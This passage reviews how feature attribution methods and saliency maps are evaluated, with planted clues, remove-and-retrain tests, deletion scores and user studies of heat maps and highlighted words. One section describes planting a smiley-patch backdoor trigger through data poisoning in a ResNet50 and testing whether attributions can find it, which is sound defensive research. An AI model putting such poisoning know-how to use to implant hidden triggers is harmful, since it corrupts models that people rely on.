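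Checking whether a map is correct requires knowing what the network relies on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of pairs of bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered every image in one class. Some alterations added a watermark, while others blurred a region or shifted its colours. Because the labels were random, a network could do better than chance only by using the alteration.

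Of the 100 trained networks, 70 got over 95% of the test images right. Nearly all of the attribution for these 70 networks should fall on the region where the alteration does or could appear. SHAP did better than plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, but when the region covered 40% of the image, it put on average only 69% of its attribution there. Random scores would have put about 40% there.

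The maps were better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence, although a network can use either as evidence. If only one class has watermarks, a corner without one is a good reason to predict the other class. None of the methods reliably found fainter alterations, which are the clues developers are most likely to miss without help.

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to beer reviews. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so only the articles could reveal the label. An LSTM classifier with an attention layer classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, but only 8.6% of its attention went to the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Over 11 training runs, the articles' average share of attention was 10.3%.

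The LSTM may have caused a small part of this failure by spreading each article's information to neighbouring words. The attention maps sometimes rose around an article compared with its immediate neighbours. But a developer reading the coloured words would have had almost no chance of noticing that the classifier depended on "the" and "a", so the result is evidence against using attention as an attribution over words in these models.

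Models that select a rationale did much better. When Zhou's group allowed them enough words, Lei and colleagues' generator-encoder model and HardKuma, the version with differentiable gates, both selected nearly all the articles and little else. At the lowest selection rate, however, HardKuma tended to pick the first few words of each review.

They then made the task harder by splitting each review in two. In one half, the articles depended on the label, and in the other, each article was "a" or "the" at random. The rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but some came from the uninformative half, especially with the generator and encoder. The classifier does receive these words, so the guarantee that it used nothing outside the rationale still holds, but not every selected word mattered.

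### More complicated rules

Networks may combine several clues instead of relying on one, such as a watermark. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, trained networks on small black images that could contain a large white box, a small white box and the letter A or B. They labelled the images by seven rules and confirmed that the networks followed them. The simplest rules depended on one object. A harder rule gave the label 1 only if both boxes were present, which is the "both" model applied to images. Another based the label on the large box if the small box was present, and on the letter otherwise.

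With the simple rules, most methods put over half of their attribution on the right object on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation did not. With the harder rules, the averages mostly fell below half. In images that mixed relevant and irrelevant objects, only one version of LRP put over half of its attribution on the relevant objects for every combination of objects, and only on the rule about both boxes.

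Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object, whichever rule the network followed. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for networks that ignored it. Someone with only the maps couldn't have worked out which rule a network was following.

Plain gradients did badly here even with the simple rules, although they had passed the weight test. Integrated Gradients did fairly well, despite having kept the bird's outline in the weight test, probably partly because the background was black. With a black baseline, a black background automatically scores zero, so all the attribution falls on objects. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell far short of half in its worst cases, even with the simple rules.

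The correct map isn't always obvious. Under the rule that checks for the large box whenever the small one is present, an image with only the small box gets the label 0. The benchmark treats a map that highlights the small box as correct, but the label depends just as much on the absence of the large box, which has no location to highlight.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in an image classifier that otherwise worked normally. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs and, for each trigger, added a small patch and a false label to about one photograph in 3,000. Afterwards, pasting a smiley emoji anywhere into a photograph made the network label the photograph "bullfrog" about 96% of the time.

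They applied 16 attribution methods, plus an edge detector for comparison, to images containing such patches and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's location. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on both ResNet50 and VGG19. Plain gradients, LIME and sampled Shapley values did a little better than it on average, but most of the other methods did not.

This measure suits occlusion, which tends to produce solid areas like the patch. A gradient map could have all its bright pixels inside the patch and still correlate poorly with it, because most of the patch would stay dark. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion works poorly for very small or very large features and for evidence spread over several places. Still, this should have been an easy case, because the patch was large and obvious and the methods received images that contained it. In practice,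 a developer may not have any image that triggers the fault.

### Removing and retraining

Planted clues are artificial, so researchers also test attributions on ordinary data, usually with the deletion test. But deleting pixels creates images unlike those the model was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. Networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in this way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for classification, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

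Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), builds the training into the measurement:

1. Compute a map for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, for example the top 10% or 50%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If a map is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest removes the informative ones, so a new network trained on the altered images should do badly. Hooker's team repeated the training five times for each method and each amount of removal, on three datasets.

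Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, even though it averages 15 noisy ones. Two related methods did far better than random. One squares each noisy map before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean.

ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar images by retraining, but it then measures the accuracy of a new network instead of the one the map explains. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two features, x1 and x2, that each reveal the label. The original network uses only x1, and a faithful map highlights x1. When x1 is removed, the new network learns to use x2 and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues knew that redundancy could hide a drop in accuracy, so they remove several different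 amounts of the input so that accuracy will fall suddenly once all the redundant evidence is gone.

In 2021, Andreas Madsen and colleagues proposed a recursive masking-and-retraining test for text. After each round, they compute new scores with the retrained model and use them to choose which words to mask next, which makes the test less likely to miss redundant evidence. They found that the most faithful method depended on both the model and the task. However, the final result describes a series of models rather than the one a developer started with. Madsen's later approach avoids this by training a single model on masked text.

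### What the removed pixels look like

ROAR is also biased towards certain shapes of removed region. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of choosing pixels to remove from bird photographs at random, without using a network. One removes scattered pixels and the other removes a single rectangle. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks. Under ROAR, lower accuracy counts as evidence of a better map.

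| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| One rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

Neither procedure gives any information about what a network relies on, but ROAR would rank the rectangle far above the scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can reconstruct most of what scattered gaps hide, but not most of what one large hole hides.

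Blurring a method's maps can therefore improve its ROAR score, even though blurring uses only the map and can't add any information about the network. Blurring the maps improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and another way of smoothing them improved it in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a later variant of ROAR meant to reduce such distortions. Among unblurred maps, differences in smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

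Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the network. Suppose an image has two pixels and only the left one is related to the label. A map that highlights whichever pixel the network uses will sometimes highlight the one on the right. A map that always highlights the left pixel contains no information about the network, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing that pixel always removes the information about the label. ROAR therefore partly measures where the data contains information about the label.

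They recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores. Their experiments cover only images. Neighbouring words are much less alike than neighbouring pixels, so the bias may be weaker in text, but someone would have to test this.

A retrained network can also learn from the mask itself. If a map outlines a bird exactly, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. Schwenke and Atzmueller measured this leak for 14 attribution methods on their data built from logical functions. They masked the inputs that scored low and retrained the networks. Depending on the method, the retrained networks were 22 to 54 percentage points more accurate than the visible inputs could logically justify. Sensible guessing explains part of this, but 4 to 21 points remained after allowing for it, so the pattern of masks must have revealed some of the answers.

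### Counting how many words remain

Deletion tests for text have another fault, which is that they can reward a method simply for keeping more of the input. Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed two scores in 2024, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, that avoid a hard cut-off between important and unimportant words. Each word's score, from 0 to 1, becomes the probability of keeping its embedding, and zeros replace the embeddings that aren't kept. The scores then compare how far the model's predicted probabilities shift:

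Soft-NS = (shift with no words − shift with the kept words) / shift with no words

Soft-NC = shift when high-scored words are likely to be removed / shift with no words

Soft-NS tests sufficiency. If removing every word shifts the model's output probabilities by 0.8, and keeping some words reduces the shift to 0.2, Soft-NS is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. Negative values count as zero. Soft-NC tests necessity by reversing each word's chances of being kept and removed, so a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of removal.

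In January 2026, Huang and Chan pointed out that a method with higher scores overall keeps more words, which makes it easier for the model to reproduce its original output. Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words on average. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words. The correction preserves the ranking of the words and makes every method keep the same number on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under a curve. The corrected scores are called π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

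The table shows both versions of the sufficiency score for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews. The two columns use different scales, so only the order of the methods can be compared between them.

| Method | Words kept before correction | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
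| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

Before the correction, random scores ranked above every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which also keeps many words. Afterwards, random scores ranked last, and attention went from the lowest score in the table to the highest. The original Soft-NS score therefore mostly measured how high a method's attribution scores were overall.

The corrected tests still do not reliably distinguish good attributions from random ones. For Mistral 7B on the short film-review sentences of SST2, random scores had the best π-Soft-NC of the nine methods. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept, or for π-Soft-NC removed, more than about half of the words. Replacing embeddings with zeros also produces inputs unlike those the models were trained on, so the correction addresses only one of the two main faults of deletion.

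Averages over datasets can also mislead. Grad-ELLM has the best average π-Soft-NC for Llama over five datasets, at 0.919, but its lead comes entirely from the question-answering dataset BoolQ. Over the other four, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and ordinary attention averages 0.57. The BoolQ scores are strangely high, going above 2, because removing the words with high attributions changes the output more than removing every word does.

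### Comparing maps with experts' marks

An attribution can also be tested without altering the input, by comparing it with where an expert sees the evidence. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues published a benchmark comparing seven saliency methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, probably in part because Grad-CAM uses a coarse grid.

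This is a useful test for a hospital that wants software to point at an abnormality. It measures localisation, and also plausibility, since the radiologists' outlines show where an expert would expect the evidence to be. But it doesn't measure faithfulness, because the classifier may have used other evidence.

Zhou and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of its X-rays and a general hospital does not. Patients at the centre are more likely to have cancer, so a classifier can learn to predict cancer from the stamp. A faithful map would highlight the corner and have no overlap with the radiologist's outline. An unfaithful map that always highlighted the lungs would overlap more with the outline and so score better, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on the stamp.

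Poor overlap can therefore mean that the map is wrong or that the classifier is using the wrong evidence, and the score can't show which. Even an accurate classifier may use evidence that an expert wouldn't mark. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a baseball bat from the player and the glove. Such a network can still be accurate because players, gloves and bats usually appear together.

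The same limit applies to ERASER's comparison with human-marked words and to AnswerMap's agreement test. Overlap with a marked region is evidence of faithfulness only if we know independently that the model uses that region, as we can when the clue was planted.

### Relations that one score per input can't show

Some failures come from the form of an attribution rather than from a bad method. Schwenke and Atzmueller built 21 datasets using AND, OR and XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. They also included inputs that had no effect on the answer. A method made a mistake if it scored any input needed for the answer lower than one of these irrelevant inputs.

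Among networks that had learned their task perfectly, Integrated Gradients made such a mistake in about 26% of cases, the lowest rate of the 14 methods. The rate was 28% for Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed Adebayo's weight test, 45% for Kernel SHAP and 48% for attention. These figures give the two possible answers equal weight. XOR was difficult for all the methods.

Shapley values show why XOR is hard. The table uses a baseline of (0, 0).

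| Model | Input | Model's output | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 0), OR and XOR have the same map of Shapley values, but changing x2 to 1 would change XOR's output and not OR's. At (1, 1), each input to XOR raises the output by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second, so its average effect is zero. The map is then the same as for a model that ignores both inputs. This is a small case of what the impossibility theorems describe. The Shapley values here are exact, so a more accurate estimate wouldn't distinguish the models.

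Scores for pairs of inputs can separate some of these cases. At (1, 1), the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 for XOR and 0 for the model that ignores its inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller also built simple classifiers from the attributions and checked how often the classifiers' predictions matched the networks'. For all 14 methods, agreement was higher on average with scores for pairs than with one score per input, even though many of the pair scores were rearranged single scores. For attention, agreement rose from 60% to 76%.

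They suspect that XOR is rare in real images and text, where an answer usually depends on combinations of features that can each take several forms. That seems plausible for photographs, since seeing a dog seldom counts against there being a cat. It seems less so for text, because negation works like XOR. In a review, "dull" and "not lively" are negative, while "lively" and "not dull" are positive. If the baseline is "lively" without "not", Shapley values for the "negative" score give both words of "not dull" a zero. The map would be blank, although changing either word would reverse the meaning.

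## What people understand from heat maps and highlighted text

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can leave people with false beliefs about a model. Whoever turns the scores into colours may do it misleadingly, and viewers have to guess what the colours mean and may guess wrong.

### From scores to colours

Suppose a method gives three patches of a photograph scores of 0.4, 0.6 and −0.8. If the map shows only the size of the scores, the third patch is the brightest. If it shows only positive scores, the third patch is blank. If it uses red for positive scores and blue for negative ones, the third patch appears as strong evidence against the label.

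Designers usually rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 before they assign colours. If they do this separately for each image, a map with a top score of 0.02 looks as vivid as one with a top score of 2. They may also pick a lower limit p₀ and an upper limit p₁:

colour strength = (score − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Scores below the lower limit, p₀, get no colour, scores above the upper limit, p₁, get full colour, and colour strength rises linearly in between. With limits of 0 and 1, patches scoring 0.4 and 0.6 look fairly similar. With limits of 0.3 and 0.7, their colour strengths are 0.25 and 0.75. With a single threshold of 0.5, the first patch gets no colour and the second gets full colour.

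Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured how much these choices matter. They showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps that matched an object imperfectly. Each person saw nine versions of a map, made with different limits, and picked the ones that captured the object. A third of the participants saw heat maps, a third contour lines and a third masks that only marked pixels as in or out.

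Participants accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map extended beyond the object, but only 2.4 when it covered too little. When the overlap with the object was fairly good, they also accepted heat maps and contour lines more readily than masks, apparently because they could discount the faint regions. A designer can therefore make a map more convincing by lowering a threshold, and probably also by smoothing, without adding any information about the network. Participants only compared the map with the object, so the task measured plausibility.

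*SketchXplain* (2026), which tested how well people read facial expressions from brief views of different visualisations, points out that combining a saliency map with the photograph also gives viewers information from the photograph itself. Someone may recognise a smile in the photograph and wrongly credit the map.

### How people read coloured words

Schuff and colleagues tested whether people read the colours in a text as intended. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded red, supposedly to explain an AI system that judged sentiment. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

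In fact, the shades were random and differed for each participant. A word's colour was therefore unrelated to its length or meaning, so any effect of length or meaning on the ratings had to come from the reader. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings to separate these effects from the effect of colour and from each person's rating habits.

They then repeated the study twice, once with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking system, and once with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores. The table shows which factors besides colour strength affected the ratings.

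| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes |
| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| How far into the session the sentence came | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's colour within its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes |
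| Position, capital letters and grammatical role | no | yes | no |

In the first study, importance ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the initial rise occurred because longer words have a larger coloured area, which makes them seem more important. Ratings were lower in long sentences and rose gradually during the session. Words with strong sentiment also got higher ratings, so people seem to have confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant couldn't see why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3, despite its red colour.

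Colour had by far the largest effect on people's ratings, so the display mostly worked. But people would tend to underrate very short words with no sentiment, even if the map coloured them correctly. This is a problem when a classifier uses such words as a shortcut, like the one Zhou and colleagues trained on beer reviews, which relies on "the" and "a".

The third study also compared the ordinary colours with two possible fixes. One was a bar chart in which every word has a bar of the same width, which removed the effect of word length. The other used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and lightened or darkened them to compensate. This removed the drift during the session but distorted the effect of word length in a different way.

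Most of the other biases remained with both repairs. The researchers had expected bars to stop people from judging words relative to the rest of the sentence, since a bar has a fixed top and bottom, but the bars didn't. Colour correction can also give two words with the same score different shades. Bars therefore look like the better choice for short texts, but they can't be used for the pixels of a photograph, where the map has to sit on the picture or beside it.

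### Who marked the text, and why

People highlight text for many reasons, such as to remember it, to summarise it or to flag something surprising. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that readers assume a purpose behind a model's highlights too. They describe two likely assumptions:

- The highlight is a summary. The model first picked out the useful parts of the text and then based its decision on them.
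- The highlight is evidence. The model decided first, perhaps using the whole text, and then picked out something that supports the decision.

One of their examples is a long, mixed review of a book holder. The reviewer calls it nice and sturdy but a little too expensive. The model labels the review positive and highlights only "nice". If the highlight is a summary, the model ignored the price and the sturdiness, which would be a serious fault. If it is evidence, "nice" is just one word on the positive side, and the model may have weighed everything sensibly. The highlight looks the same either way, but a customer disputing the decision would need a different argument in each case.

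Both readings can be wrong for systems that select words and then predict from them, because the selector may have already determined the label "positive" before it selects "nice". In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor. A reader would think the system had innocently misunderstood the review, although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the prediction.

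This kind of hidden decision is hard to rule out. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on only the positions of the selected words, and for film reviews it predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the model's own predictor used the positions.

They propose making the evidence reading true by design:

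1. The model predicts a label from the full text.
2. A selector picks some words that support this label.
3. The same model runs on those words alone, to check that it gives the same label.

The selector can't influence the decision, because the model has already made it. The highlighted words alone are also enough for this model to produce the same label. But the highlight gives no information about the words left out, so a reader who takes it for a summary will still be wrong. An interface could prevent some of this confusion with a caption such as "these words alone lead to the same answer".

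### Predicting what a network will do

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to make such predictions. Participants guessed whether a network would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. They could study 12 similar photographs with the network's results, including correct detections, misses and false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples, with red for evidence in favour and blue for evidence against.

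Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was only just statistically significant and amounts to less than one extra correct answer across 14 photographs. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, although participants had no way of knowing this.

Participants found the network's errors hardest to predict. Across all participants, accuracy was 79% for correct detections, 47% for false alarms and 37% for misses. With maps, it was still only 49% for false alarms and 44% for misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to compare these cases, but the result is discouraging for people who want to use maps to anticipate failures. Maps of missed objects usually highlighted very little, so they didn't show what the network had missed.

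The maps changed what people paid attention to. When participants with maps listed the features they thought the network used, 84% were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% for participants without maps. Those with maps also mentioned colour and background less often. This helps if the network relies on ears, but it may hurt if the network relies on lighting, which isn't in any one place.

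In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled how correct the heat maps were to test whether better attributions would solve the problem. They used wavy lines instead of photographs so that participants couldn't rely on recognising objects. Each line's class depended on a peak or valley hidden among similar bumps. A heat map marked where to look but didn't reveal the class.

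Baer and colleagues gave 200 participants 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials in which participants predicted the class. The researchers reduced correctness by sliding the highlighted region partly off the feature.

| Overlap between the highlight and the true feature | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

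The difference between maps with 100% and 85% accuracy was inconclusive, but at 70% the maps had lost most of their value. No participant at 70% or 55% got more than three quarters of the trials right. Even with perfect maps, some people did very well while others stayed near chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

This experiment used no real model, and its exact thresholds probably don't carry over to photographs or text. But it is the clearest evidence that a map's correctness matters to people, and that correctness alone isn't enough.

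Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their own accuracy only when the maps were fully correct. People with faulty maps therefore couldn't tell how well they understood the AI. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings, such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), in which 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used a better design, in which 200 people named the object a heat map focused on before they learned the answer and rated the map. This tests whether people can identify a map's target, but not whether the model used the highlighted region.

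### Judging whether an answer is right

People may care less about predicting a classifier than about knowing when to believe it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the label;
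- a map from a program that highlights the most prominent object and has no connection to the classifier;
- the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

The classifier had labeled some of the photographs correctly and made ordinary errors on others, and the researchers had altered the rest to fool it. The table shows how often participants judged the label correctly.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
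|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, none of the maps was significantly better than another, and people did best when shown similar photographs. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and similar photographs made people perform significantly worse. A map that covers a dog's body doesn't show which detail distinguishes its breed, and most people don't know the breeds well enough to work it out.

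The results for heat maps look better when limited to unaltered ImageNet photographs in their normal proportions. A rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heat maps up to 88.8%. However, the prominent-object maps helped by a similar amount. Since those maps contain no information about the classifier, much of the gain may have come from directing attention to the object rather than from explaining the decision.

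Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores of how well a map matches a box drawn around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, so the best score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Extremal Perturbation, and for Grad-CAM on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People were often right even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves. These scores measure localisation, so the result doesn't show that deletion tests are equally poor guides to usefulness.

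The researchers dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP from the study after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. In a follow-up with machine learning experts, similar photographs scored higher than Grad-CAM, 77% to 68%, but there were only 11 participants.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Some found benefits, but findings of no effect were more common, and it wasn't unusual for maps to make performance worse. Maps also led people to assume the AI was correct and to agree with it even when it was wrong or uncertain.

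Highlighted words have a somewhat better record. Nguyen and colleagues list several studies in which highlighting helped people classify text, for example by sentiment. But they also cite Bansal and colleagues, who traced such an improvement to people accepting the AI's answers more often, whether or not the answers were right. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment on fake reviews in which highlighted words increased people's trust in the predictions even when the words were chosen at random. If the AI is usually right, trusting it more makes people more accurate, so a study can find a benefit even if no one understood the model better.

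### Which question a map answers

A user who looks at a picture of a husky may wonder why the classifier chose that breed, or why it labeled the image a dog at all. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such questions in two ways. A question can be about one label alone or a contrast, as in "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" It can also be about a single class or a group of classes, such as all dogs or all cars.

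With most attribution methods, one can answer all of these questions by changing the output to be explained. The output is one class score minus the other for a contrast, and the sum of its class scores for a group. Suppose the slopes for a patch showing the nose are 0.5 for "husky" and 0.5 for "shih-tzu", and the slopes for the pointed ears are 0.4 and −0.2. An ordinary map for "husky" highlights both patches. In the contrast, the nose gets 0 and the ears get 0.6, so only the ears are highlighted. If these were the only two breeds, the map for "dog" would give the nose 1.0 and the ears 0.2. Someone who wanted to know about the breed but got the map for "dog" would wrongly conclude that the nose was decisive.

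Elisha and colleagues designed a deletion test for each of four kinds of question. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the image and tracked the probabilities of the relevant classes. They tested ten methods on four networks and three datasets. The table shows results for three of the methods on ResNet-50 and ImageNet; higher scores are better. IIA, or Iterated Integrated Attributions, combines gradients from several layers of the network.

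| Question | Output explained | IIA | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | one class minus another | 25.1 | 22.6 | 13.5 |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | one class minus the rest of its group | 5.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Why a car? | sum over a group | 46.2 | 42.6 | 27.6 |
| Why a car and not a truck? | one group minus another | 36.4 | 32.5 | 23.5 |

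IIA ranked first on all four questions for every network and dataset, though some of the researchers who ran the comparison had also developed it. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on each question, so these results give little reason to change the method from one question to the next, though the output does have to change.

Elisha and colleagues also conclude from the higher scores in the last two rows that groups are easier to explain than single classes. This is doubtful, because each row uses a different formula. The score for "Why a car?" averages the fall in probability over a group of at least five classes. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average can't fall by more than 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the scores are percentages, a score of 46.2 is impossible, and if they are on some other scale, it isn't clear that the rows can be compared.

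The framework is meant for images, but Elisha and colleagues suggest extending it to text, with questions such as "Why positive and not negative?" The contrast adds nothing for a classifier with only those two labels, because their probabilities add up to 1. The difference between them is therefore 2p − 1, where p is the probability of "positive", and its gradient map has the same pattern as the ordinary one. The contrast matters more for a language model, which chooses each word from thousands of alternatives.

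Elisha and colleagues didn't test their contrastive maps on people. Researchers could easily add these maps to Nguyen and colleagues' dog-breed task. An ordinary heat map may have failed there partly because it highlighted the features that identify a dog, when people needed to see the features that identify the breed.
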